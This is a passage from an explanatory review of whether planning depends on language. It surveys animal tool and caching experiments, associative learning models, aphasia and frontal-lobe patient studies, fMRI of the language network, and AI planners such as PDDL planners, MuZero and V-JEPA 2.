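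Lind's simulation uses a learning rate of 0.2 and gives food a value of 6. It also subtracts a small amount for each action, which makes little difference and is left out here. If the bottle cap and the human start with no learned value, a raven's training goes roughly like this. The first time the raven hands over the cap and gets food, the sight of the human gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the raven picks up a cap and meets the human, the cap gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With each round the human's value climbs towards 6 and the cap's value follows. After 35 rounds both are very close to 6, and so is the value v of picking up the cap.

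In the model, the simulated raven chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value. If picking up the cap has a value of 6, eating the kibble 2 and taking any of the three useless objects about 0.3, the raven picks up the cap about 97% of the time. It gives up the kibble without thinking about any later meeting, because the cap has become worth more than the kibble.

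This also answers the argument from first trials, since training had given the cap its value before the first test. The 17-hour delay fits this account too, because animals remember learned values for a long time. Lind attributes the effect of the delay to how often a choice was rewarded. When the birds could use the object at once, every correct choice led directly to food, which strengthened the habit. As with the birds, performance in the simulation fell when kibble appeared on the tray and became nearly perfect without the delay.

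When Lind removed the learned value w from the model, picking up the cap never led directly to anything of value, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the kibble. Researchers who test only for learning without w may therefore be wrong to rule out "association" altogether. Self-control is also less special than it seems. Lind points out that sunfish and shore crabs pass up poor prey when better prey is plentiful.

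The simulation also reproduced the lower scores of Mulcahy and Call's apes, which had had less training and no chance to learn that the other objects were useless. But simulated ravens did worse than real ones with the stone, and they chose the kibble less often in the bottle cap task. Even a good fit would show only that ravens could have learned this way.

The dispute is partly about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi, in a later reply to critics, defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind replies that his model meets this definition. If planning means finding a sequence of actions before taking the first one, however, the simulated raven does not plan. It takes whichever object has the highest value, and the order of its steps comes from training.

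Lind finds it odd that researchers credit associative learning with beating people at Go and chess but deny that it could explain a raven's behaviour. The comparison is loose, since the Go program, AlphaGo, combined learned values with a search through possible future moves. Lind's model has no such search, and the main dispute is whether animals do.

### Crows that had to match the tool to the task

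In the ape and raven experiments, the same object was right every time. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which the most valuable object was often the wrong one. The idea came partly from a study in which children saw a problem, then chose between two objects that had both been useful before, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem. A child or an animal that passes the ordinary spoon test may therefore just be picking the object it likes best.

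The team included researchers who had argued for and against animal planning, and they registered their design before running the experiment. The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to make a platform collapse, and a hook to drop into a food dispenser. They then learned the test's timetable. A crow saw a baited apparatus for one minute, then moved to the next compartment, out of sight of the apparatus. Five minutes later it chose one object from a box containing the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could use the object it had chosen.

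In the second stage of training, the apparatus was always the tube. In half the trials the tube held meat, and the crow did best to take the stick. In the other half it held only apple while the box offered meat, and the crow did best to take the meat. In the test, the crows saw the platform or the dispenser, which they had never encountered on this schedule. A crow relying on past rewards should have taken the stick, because the stick had been the useful tool throughout the second stage.

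Three of the nine crows failed the tool training and two failed to learn the timetable. Of the four that took the test, one chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3. Guessing among the five objects would give about 2 correct choices. The crows never picked the ball or the apple, possibly because they had learned to ignore them, but the three successful birds did significantly better than chance even if only the other three objects count as options.

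Lind's model can't produce this result as it stands. The right tool depended on which apparatus the crow had seen five minutes earlier, so a fixed value for each tool would not make a bird take the stone in one trial and the hook in the next. A defender of association could add a memory of the last apparatus seen and learned pairings of platform with stone and dispenser with hook. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out association, and they propose a test in which the crow sees the apparatus removed or destroyed before choosing. A crow that has only learned the pairings should still take the tool, while one that chooses tools for future use should take the apple.

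This is the strongest evidence of planning among the tool experiments, but it comes from only three birds. Explaining it by association also requires many added assumptions. An animal that remembers a problem it can no longer see, recalls what solves it, and carries the solution to where the problem will reappear is doing much of what people do when they plan an errand.

### A test that neither explanation passed

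In the 2007 experiment, the room where the jays had gone without breakfast was also the room where they would next go without it, so a bird evening out its food stores would act the same as a bird planning ahead. Amodio and colleagues, including Nicola Clayton from the 2007 team, separated the two explanations in a test with Eurasian jays.

The jays visited three rooms in a repeating three-day order, and two foods alternated from day to day. A jay that found peanuts in room A on day 1, macadamia nuts on day 4 and peanuts on day 7 should expect macadamia nuts there on day 10. If it plans ahead, it should hide peanuts in the room, because it will already have macadamia nuts. If it evens out its stores, it should hide macadamia nuts, because it has found them there less often.

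The jays showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. The researchers compared 13 statistical models of where the birds hid food. In the best model, which had a probability of 99.7%, each bird had a favourite food and ignored the differences between rooms. The best planning model had a probability of 0.14%, and compensatory caching had 0.001%. Because the schedule might have been too hard, the researchers ran a second experiment in which each room either had food or had none. The birds again spread their stores evenly across the rooms.

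The data were thin, since only six birds took the first test, and one of them hid nothing and another hid a single nut. The experiment also used a different species from the 2007 study and a schedule that required a bird to work out two cycles of different lengths, so it was not a repeat of the original and does not overturn it. But it did test two explanations of the earlier results in a new setting, and the data supported neither. Until someone replicates the 2007 result with a design that can distinguish between those explanations, the jays are weaker evidence for planning than is often assumed.

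*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) extends the associative account to hidden food, which Lind's model did not cover. Its model of a caching bird combines hunger levels, learning from rewards, and an associative memory of what the bird hid, where and when.

### Preparing for two outcomes

Plans often have to allow for more than one outcome, as when someone unsure of the weather packs both an umbrella and sunglasses. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested whether young children and great apes could do this, using a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter dropped a treat in at the top, and it came out of one of two openings at the bottom. Four-year-olds put a hand under each opening straight away and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes covered one opening and tried to guess the side. Later studies with primates have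 had mixed results.

Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the task to 12 elephants in Thailand. An elephant can cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk into one and curling the trunk under the other. Most had about 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner. Eight of the twelve covered both openings at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old called Nammei, did so regularly. Nammei took 205 trials to find the method, then used it in 46% of later solo trials and caught the food in 61.5% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing a side.

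That is far from the children's immediate solution and looks more like trial-and-error learning than foresight. But the task was harder for elephants. A trunk curled under an opening catches food less well than a hand, and the researchers did not demonstrate the tube first, as others had done for the children. An animal that knows the odds and is content with half the food could also reasonably cover one opening every time.

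In pairs, the elephants got the food in 60.1% of trials, and two of the six pairs did better than Nammei alone. Two animals that each guard one opening are prepared for both outcomes, so a group can behave as if it had a plan even if none of its members understands that two outcomes are possible.

Two-year-olds, who already talk, did no better than the apes. If language helps explain why the four-year-olds did better, its contribution must depend on something that develops after age two.

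### Whether animals look ahead

Even if the critics are right about every tool and food experiment, that would not show that animals lack foresight, because there are other ways to test for it.

One approach is to record from the brain. Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Davies and Clayton review recordings in which a rat pauses at a choice point in a maze and its place cells fire in sequences that represent other places, including ones it has visited and ones it may go to next. The rat carries on with what it is doing, so it is not confusing these places with its current location. An animal that merely followed learned values would not need to represent the route ahead. The recordings don't by themselves show that the rat uses these sequences to choose its route, but they weaken the claim that representing a future event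 requires language.

Researchers can also watch wild animals that signal what they are about to do. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, followed 15 adult male orangutans in a Sumatran swamp forest. These males give loud calls in one direction, and females use the calls to stay within earshot. The researchers measured the angle between the direction of each call and the male's later direction of travel. If the two were unrelated, the angle would average 90 degrees. For evening calls made near the sleeping nest, the typical angle stayed between about 50 and 70 degrees the next day until four in the afternoon.

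The link between a male orangutan's call and his later direction of travel was loose, but it lasted overnight. The males changed direction from day to day, so they were not just following a fixed route. The call conveys a direction but has no grammar. Van Schaik and colleagues allow that many animals schedule their travel well by inborn rules, and a male could set out on a heading without picturing its destination. But these observations have an advantage over the laboratory experiments because nobody trained the orangutans.

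Tulving's stricter demand, that the animal consciously experience the future event, may be impossible to test. Scientists learn about conscious recall mainly from what people say about it, and Davies and Clayton note that all widely accepted signs of consciousness depend on language. If foresight counts only when it is reported, animals fail by definition, and their failure is not evidence about whether planning needs language. To answer that question, researchers need to test only what an animal can work out in advance, not what it experiences.

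### Making tools and building nests

A complicated product is weak evidence that the animal that made it designed it, because design requires working out something new. A bird's nest is intricate and meets a need its builder will have weeks later. But each species builds to a largely inherited pattern, much as spiders spin webs, and natural selection shaped most of that pattern over many generations. Better evidence of design is an animal changing what it makes when the problem changes.

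Among these animals, New Caledonian crows come closest to open-ended planning. Wild New Caledonian crows use tools, and the kinds of tools differ between populations. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) gave seven captive crows six tasks, some of which required up to three tools in sequence. For instance, a crow had to use a short tool to reach a longer one that could reach the food. Some captive crows have also joined short pieces into a compound tool long enough to reach food that no single piece could reach.

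Wimpenny and colleagues warn that several mental processes, not only working backwards from the goal, could lead an animal to use one tool to get another. Lind's equations suggest that if a long stick has often led to food, the stick itself becomes rewarding, so a crow may fetch it for its own sake and only then notice the food within reach. It is harder to explain in this way how crows put pieces together to make a pole, because the pole cannot have become rewarding before the bird first makes it. A crow could still find the combination by playing with the pieces, and would then need only to remember it.

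Some animals also invented solutions unprompted. One of Mulcahy and Call's orangutans brought back the wrong object and then shaped it until it worked as a key. A female raven in Kabadayi and Osvath's study found a way to open the box without the stone on her ninth trial, and the researchers had to drop her from the later stone experiments. *Apes produce tools for future use* describes a more systematic test in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had limited time at a baited apparatus and prepared tools beforehand. In these cases the animals adapted familiar kinds of objects to familiar kinds of problems, which is a modest form of design but goes beyond an inherited building routine.

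### How many steps, how far ahead and how new

The plans in these experiments are short. A raven has to take the stone, keep it and drop it into the box. The crows' longest sequence used three tools, which makes it about as long as the shortest plan for delivering a package from Paris to London and much shorter than the five-move Tower of London problems that children solve. The delays are more impressive, at 17 hours for the ravens and most of a day for the orangutans, but a longer wait doesn't add steps to the plan.

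The goals were rarely new. Nearly every experiment used food as the goal, and the experimenter chose the problem, supplied the tools and decided what counted as success. Van Schaik and colleagues mention one exception, a zoo chimpanzee that collected stones and bits of concrete before opening time, and even hid them, to throw at visitors. Nobody set that goal or provided the stones for the purpose. This is the closest to open-ended planning among these cases, although it involves a single animal that was observed rather than tested.

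This evidence makes it hard to maintain that all planning requires language. The crows matched tools to tasks that they could no longer see, rats' brains represent places ahead of them, and orangutans keep to a heading overnight. Explaining all of this by association would require a form of association that can do much of what a plan does. None of these animals had language, so the findings have no bearing on whether a system that has language can also plan.

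These experiments also leave open how much planning is possible without language. Few of them could have shown whether an animal can handle an open-ended problem, because an experimenter cannot explain a loose goal to a crow and has to teach each part of the task by reward, which turns it into a closed problem. People plan much further ahead and for much stranger goals than any animal in these studies. Language may be the reason, but people also differ from crows and apes in brain size, length of childhood and the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations, and a comparison between species cannot separate these causes.

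## Language and planning in the brain: patients and imaging, 1982 to 2026

People with aphasia can show what happens to a planner who loses language, which crows and orangutans can't do because they never had it. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually a stroke, and in severe cases people can't build or understand sentences. Other patients talk normally but can't organise half an hour of shopping.

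### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) studied arithmetic in three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They still recognised many single words but had lost most of their grammar. When they heard "The lion killed the man" and saw two pictures, they could not reliably pick the one with the dead man. Arithmetic can also depend on order, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

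| Test | Guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding spoken sentences like the one about the lion (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in both orders (of 40) | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The sums with brackets have their own grammar. A person who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men solved 140 of 192 such sums, and only seven of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets. Varley and colleagues conclude that adults do not need to translate arithmetic into language to solve it.

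Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, retested S.A., then 78, and also tested G.S., a 50-year-old man with equally severe aphasia. In one task, the men saw that 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1 and 8 6 becomes 6 8, and had to write what 5 9 2 becomes. Other rules were harder, such as deleting repeated numbers. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, similar to the scores of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test that involves finding the missing piece of a geometric pattern, the men solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

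Two patients can show that good reasoning without grammar is possible, but not that it is usual. Kean and colleagues studied only two because such severe aphasia is rare, and a patient with milder aphasia might reason with whatever language remained. The men may also have lost some reasoning ability despite their high scores, since someone who starts far above average can get worse and still do well. Each problem, like the delivery from Paris to London, has one right answer.

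### Planning after a stroke

In *Executive function ability in persons with aphasia*, Purdy gave people with aphasia four tests: the Tower of London, which is the disk puzzle from the experiments on inner speech, a similar puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi, a set of mazes and a card-sorting test. They were about as accurate as the comparison group on two of the four tests, but did worse on every measure of speed and efficiency.

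So they could still plan, but with difficulty. The loss of language may have caused the difficulty, or the stroke may have damaged something else that planning needs. Glosser and Goodglass (1990), in *Disorders in executive control functions*, found support for the second explanation. Aphasic patients with frontal lobe damage did much worse than those with damage further back or more widespread damage. Their difficulties in controlling their own behaviour did not depend on how badly their language was impaired. Patients with right hemisphere damage, who had no aphasia, did worse still on the visual and spatial tasks.

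Outside puzzles, a striking case of open-ended planning without language comes from a 1980 report by André Roch Lecours and Yves Joanette, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) cite in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. It describes a monk whose epileptic seizures took away his language for hours at a time. During one attack, he got off a train at the right station, found a hotel and ordered a meal by pointing at the menu, though nobody had given him a list of possible moves. But this is only one man's experience, and his language was normal between attacks, so he could draw on what he already knew about hotels and railway stations, which he had learned partly through language.

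### Where poor language and poor reasoning go together

Results from larger groups of patients are less clear-cut. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared stroke patients with and without aphasia on a card-sorting test. The patient has to match cards by colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", so the patient has to work out the rule. The examiner also changes the rule from time to time without warning. The 46 patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of six categories on average, compared with 4.4 for the 35 without.

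The better the patients understood speech, the more card-sorting categories they completed (a correlation of .46 after adjusting for factors such as age and education). The seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems completed at most one category. Five of them had Wernicke's aphasia, in which people often speak at a normal pace and with normal rhythm but make little sense. Ratings of the patients' fluency were not reliably linked to their card-sorting scores, and patients who spoke haltingly, with broken grammar, often did well.

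Baldo and colleagues think this explains why their results differ from those of studies like Varley's. Varley's three men matched about 60 of 66 words to the right pictures, so they still knew what words meant and perhaps had some inner speech. On this view, people can reason without grammar, but they reason less well when they lose the ability to form and understand meaningful language. Baldo and colleagues claim that language helps reasoning, not that it is indispensable.

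Their critics argue that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas with different functions, so a patient may lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. Kean and colleagues therefore put more weight on patients who lose one ability and keep the other. In the card-sorting study, the average injury was 126 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia and 35 in those without. The result held when Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the injury, but that adjustment does not account for which areas were damaged.

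Another of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. Thirty-seven patients with aphasia and 23 without arranged pictures into a story, which takes reasoning, and identified what was missing from drawings, which takes less. The groups differed reliably only on the story task, but the raw gaps were similar, at 26 percentage points on the story task and about 20 on the drawing task. By age norms, five patients with aphasia were significantly impaired on the story task and seven on the drawing task. If language mainly supports reasoning, more of them should have been impaired on the story task than on the drawing task.

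Even so, comprehension test scores modestly predicted problem-solving among these patients, whether or not language contributed to it, while ratings of fluent speech did not.

### Patients who could talk but not organise their errands

Shallice designed the Tower of London puzzle to study damage to the frontal lobes, and in 1982 he reported that patients with damage at the front of the left hemisphere did worse than other patients. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, used a four-disk version and found impaired planning in patients with frontal strokes but not in those with strokes elsewhere. But Cockburn, in *Performance on the Tower of London test after severe head injury*, found that the test poorly distinguished 20 patients with severe head injuries from healthy people.

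Shallice and Paul Burgess suspected that the usual tests were too structured. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three patients with head injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on tests designed to detect frontal damage. But all three were disorganised in everyday life, so Shallice and Burgess devised two tests that resemble it more closely.

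One took place in Lamb's Conduit Street, a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. Each patient received a list of errands. Most were simple purchases, such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles. Another errand was to be at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. The most demanding was to collect four facts and write them on a postcard, including the price of a pound of tomatoes, the coldest place in Britain the day before and the previous day's exchange rate for the French franc. The patients could do the errands in any order, but they had to spend as little as possible and could not enter a shop unless they bought something there.

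Each errand is easy, but the test is difficult because the list does not say where to find a weather report, which shop to try first or when to leave one errand for another. Someone who thinks ahead might notice that a single newspaper could supply both the temperature and the exchange rate, and buy it early. The shopper knows the goals but has to work out the possible actions and the best order, and can still finish everything by an inefficient route. This makes the test more open-ended than a disk puzzle, though less so than designing a house or an experiment.

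In the other test, the patients sat at a desk and had 15 minutes for six tasks, two each of dictating, arithmetic and naming pictures. They did not have time to finish them all, so the best strategy was to do some of each. Again, the patients knew how to do every part.

All three had severe difficulties with both tests, and typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something around them prompted it. For example, seeing a bakery reminds a shopper to buy bread, but nothing in the street reminds them to leave for an appointment.

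These three patients are the closest human parallel to a fluent system that can't manage an open-ended task. An examiner would have expected them to succeed based on their language and intelligence scores, and in two cases also on the usual tests of frontal damage. But the explanation points to trouble carrying out a plan more than trouble making one. A patient of this kind might write a sensible plan for Lamb's Conduit Street and then fail to follow it. Three patients are too few to show how often good language goes with such failures, but they show that it can, and that examiners had to leave the patients to manage several tasks at once to see the problem.

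### How researchers find the language network

Studies of patients with brain damage are hard to control because researchers can't choose where the damage occurs. Since the 1990s, researchers have also studied healthy brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. With fMRI, they can test whether the areas a person uses for language also become more active when that person reasons.

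To find those areas, researchers first run a short test called a localizer. A person in the scanner reads sentences, then strings of invented words such as "u blunker o stowlaf". Both require reading, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more to sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Its exact position varies, so researchers locate it in each person separately to avoid averaging it together with neighbouring areas that do something else.

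The same network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people produce sentences and when they understand them. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to those lists than to invented words, so it seems to handle both word meanings and structure. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish it from Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which appear in many textbooks. They link Broca's area to planning speech movements and Wernicke's area to perceiving speech sounds.

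Once researchers have located the network, they measure its activity during another task. Kean and colleagues did this with 29 adults, with at least 17 completing each reasoning task. For each task, they compared a condition that required more reasoning with one that required less, so that activity from seeing the problem and pressing buttons would largely cancel out.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | p |
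|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than invented words | 1.55 | < .0001 |
| Finding a rule for lists of numbers rather than applying it | 0.26 | .02 |
| Hard rather than easy logical arguments | −0.04 | .71 |
| Hard rather than easy geometric patterns | 0.15 | .12 |

The logical arguments show how the method works. Suppose that no large block is yellow. In an easy argument, people learn that a block is large and have to conclude that it isn't yellow. In a hard one, they learn that it is yellow and have to conclude that it isn't large. Both kinds activated the language network about as much as ordinary sentences did, because people had to read them, but the hard arguments didn't activate it more than the easy ones.

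Finding the rule behind a list of numbers did raise the language network's response, but the effect was only about a sixth as large as that of reading sentences, and the response was no stronger than the response to invented words. Kean and colleagues treat the effect as negligible, but this was the task in which people had to come up with possibilities themselves, and some may have put candidate rules into words as they went.

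Finding rules mainly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Damage to this network lowers people's ability to solve new problems, which fits the difficulty that patients with frontal damage have with planning. The logical arguments did not engage this network either. They engaged other frontal and parietal areas, so reasoning itself seems to be several abilities with different locations in the brain.

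In 2025, Kean, Fung and colleagues studied reasoning about physical objects in the same way, and their 2026 article counts it among the kinds of thinking that do not overlap with language. Fedorenko and colleagues list mathematics, logic, computer code, working memory and judgements about what other people think. These are components of planning, but their list of imaging results includes no planning puzzles and no task like running a set of errands in a street.

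### Language as a tool for communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Nature* in June 2024. They reason that if people think in language, losing language should destroy at least some kinds of thought, and thinking should activate the language network. Evidence from patients and brain scans contradicts both predictions for every kind of thought that researchers have tested.

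They then argue that language is not sufficient for thought either. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, yet their basic grasp of words and sentence structure is close to typical. Schizophrenia can disturb reasoning while leaving language largely intact, and many people with brain injuries reason badly but speak well. Together with the aphasia cases, these cases form a double dissociation between language and thought.

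Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the form of languages. If language evolved to carry messages, it should be easy to produce, easy to understand and hard to garble. Common words tend to be short, and languages tend to keep linked words close together, which makes sentences easier to process. They measure this closeness by adding up the distances between linked words. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the total is 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese word order. Two mixed orders that few languages use give 20 and 22.

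Ambiguity is a harder case. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that a system built for communication would not have so many words and sentences with more than one meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity saves effort, since listeners can usually tell from context whether "water" means a drink or watering plants. A language without ambiguity would need a much larger vocabulary and longer words. They add that ambiguity would be strange in a medium of thought, because our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us.

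The argument about form has little bearing on planning. A tool well adapted to one purpose can be useful for another, and Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features may have other explanations. The double dissociation is the main evidence. It is strong evidence against the claims that thought in general requires language and that good language brings good reasoning with it, but weaker evidence against the more modest view that language makes some kinds of thinking faster or more accurate.

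Fedorenko's summary for a general audience goes further than the evidence. In MIT News' *What is language for?* she says that severely affected patients "can do all the things that they could do before their injury", apart from putting their thoughts into words, and the article mentions chess and planning for future events. Some patients may well manage all this, but the people with aphasia in Purdy's study planned more slowly and less efficiently than the comparison group, and very few patients have taken a test that resembles real planning.

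### Objections to the argument

Every patient so far, apart from those with developmental disorders, grew up with language and lost either language or another ability as an adult. Language might still help a child develop reasoning that later works without it. Varley and colleagues raise this possibility, and Kean and colleagues state that their results do not address it.

Fedorenko and colleagues reply that in young children the language network is already separate from the areas for other kinds of thinking. They add that some deaf children who grow up for years with little or no language still learn mathematics, build chains of cause and effect, and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although some aspects of their reasoning develop late. The evidence from deaf children is stronger, because separate networks could still have influenced each other as they grew.

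Baldo and colleagues describe a contrary case, a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf into a hearing family and had no real exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but hardly any grammar, and said things like "The frogs are the boy holding". On pattern problems, she solved every item that only involved completing a visual design, but only 20% of those that involved relating several features. She could not put pictures in order to tell a story, though she assembled jigsaws and copied block designs at an average level or better. Her parents and two sisters did well on the same kinds of test.

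Chelsea had missed schooling as well as language. Baldo and colleagues answer that a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores, but school may train the reasoning used in pattern tests more than the skills used in jigsaws. Her family reported that she did household chores and looked after younger siblings, which takes some planning. Her case suggests that a late start in language can come with losses in abstract reasoning, but it does not show that the lack of language caused them.

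Another objection is that imaging can miss things. Blood flow changes over seconds, so scans might not detect a brief contribution from language. Kean and colleagues accept this, and suggest that recordings from inside the skull could settle it. Subtracting activity during easy arguments from activity during hard ones would also hide any contribution that language made equally to both. For most tasks, the patient studies address this problem, because someone who can't use language can't be getting hidden help from it. But the logical arguments consisted of sentences, so people with severe aphasia could not take that test, and the evidence that this kind of logic doesn't depend on language comes mainly from the scans.

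*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) reports that the language network responds when healthy people judge pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of them. Yet S.A. and P.R., two of the patients from the arithmetic study, did as well as healthy people on such pictures. The network seems to be active during the task without being needed for it. This slightly qualifies the claim that the network is inactive during thinking. It also shows why evidence from patients matters so much, since scans alone can make language look more important than it is.

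Some followers of Chomsky reject the terms of the debate. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts and does not merely express them. "Language" here means an abstract system for combining ideas, of the kind that Asoulin also says underlies English or Italian. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language network already fits this description, since it works the same way for speech, writing and signs, yet it shows little activity during reasoning.

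A defender of Watumull could say that the combining system lies elsewhere in the brain. Varley and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which grammar and arithmetic share one mechanism and aphasia cuts only language off from it, and their data cannot rule this out. But if S.A. still has the system that creates thought even though he can't produce or follow a simple sentence, then that system is not what makes people fluent, and how well someone talks is a poor measure of how well it works.

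Kean and colleagues leave open whether language and logic separate because they place such different demands on any system that performs them, or because of an accident of human evolution. They point out that researchers can now test this in artificial neural networks.

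## Planners without language, and fluent models that could not plan, 2017 to 2024

Brain damage rarely removes exactly one ability, so neurologists have to argue about what else a patient lost. Abilities are easier to separate in machines. By 2023, engineers had built planners without giving them any language, and had trained other systems almost entirely on text, which they could then test for planning.

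### Moving four blocks

Classical planners read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL file lists the facts that are true at the start and those that must be true at the end. It also describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can occur, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false.

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem with four blocks, where red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four moves, one of each kind that the rules allow.

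| Move | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, yellow is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, and orange is clear |
| 2. Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4. Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, red is clear | Orange is on red, red is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

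Four blocks and a hand allow 125 different states. A planner could visit them all, but larger problems have far too many, so it needs a way to tell promising moves from poor ones. At the start, it can lift only yellow or red. A common method scores each move by solving an easier version of the remaining problem, in which any fact that becomes true stays true. For example, an empty hand still counts as empty after it picks something up. After lifting yellow, the easier problem takes three more moves (put down yellow, pick up orange, stack it). After lifting red, it takes four, because the planner still has to uncover orange. The planner therefore explores lifting yellow first.

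The planner does not use the meanings of the words, so replacing "orange" with "planet" and "unstack" with "feast" throughout the file would not change its calculation. Drew McDermott put problems disguised in this way into the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the entrants were relying on the rules alone. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved all of them, disguised or not, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

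A classical planner can't do anything, however, until somebody has decided which facts matter and written the file.

### Planning without a rule book

MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, does not need the rules. Its predecessor AlphaZero (2017) learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but its programmers had given it the rules, so it could work out exactly where each move led. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its moves with three neural networks:

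1. The first network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state s.
2. The second takes s and a possible action a, and gives a predicted reward and a new hidden state. It does the job of the rules.
3. The third takes any hidden state and gives a probability for each next action, along with an estimate of how well the game will go from there.

Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to build a tree of imagined futures. It starts from the present state and follows the branch with the highest value of

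Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average result so far of taking action a, and P is the probability that the third network gave it. N(s) is the number of actions tried from this state, N(s,a) is the number of times a was tried, and c is close to 1.25. Suppose the search has tried move A nine times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.2, and move B once, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3. A scores about 0.58 and B about 0.99, so the search tries B next, although A has done better so far. When the search reaches a new imagined state, it estimates that state's value and updates the averages along the path that led there.

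After 800 such rounds in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero plays one of the moves it tried most often, observes the real result and starts a new search. Training then adjusts the third network's first guesses towards the outcome of the search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

Unlike the simulated ravens in Lind's model, MuZero plans, because it compares sequences of actions before taking the first one. But it does so within a single game and towards a fixed kind of reward. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in which MuZero and two similar systems failed to adjust their plans when the rewards changed.

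Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, plans from video. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of footage by having it predict a compressed description of hidden parts of each clip. Meta then added about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with the movements it made, so that the model could predict the result of a movement. To plan, the system receives a photograph of the goal. It samples many short sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, keeps the ones that end closest to the photograph, and samples again near those. The arm makes the first movement, and the system plans again from the new camera image.

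Robot arms in laboratories new to the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. For these tasks the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so people had done part of the planning, though the planning involved no text.

### Why text prediction might have been enough

As language models improved, many researchers expected them to plan without special training. Human writing is full of recipes, project schedules, annotated chess games and accounts of people getting out of trouble. To predict the next step of a plan reliably, a model would have to learn what makes that step the right one. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, illustrated the general idea in 2023 with the example of a detective novel, where a system that can predict the murderer's name on the last page has in some sense solved the case.

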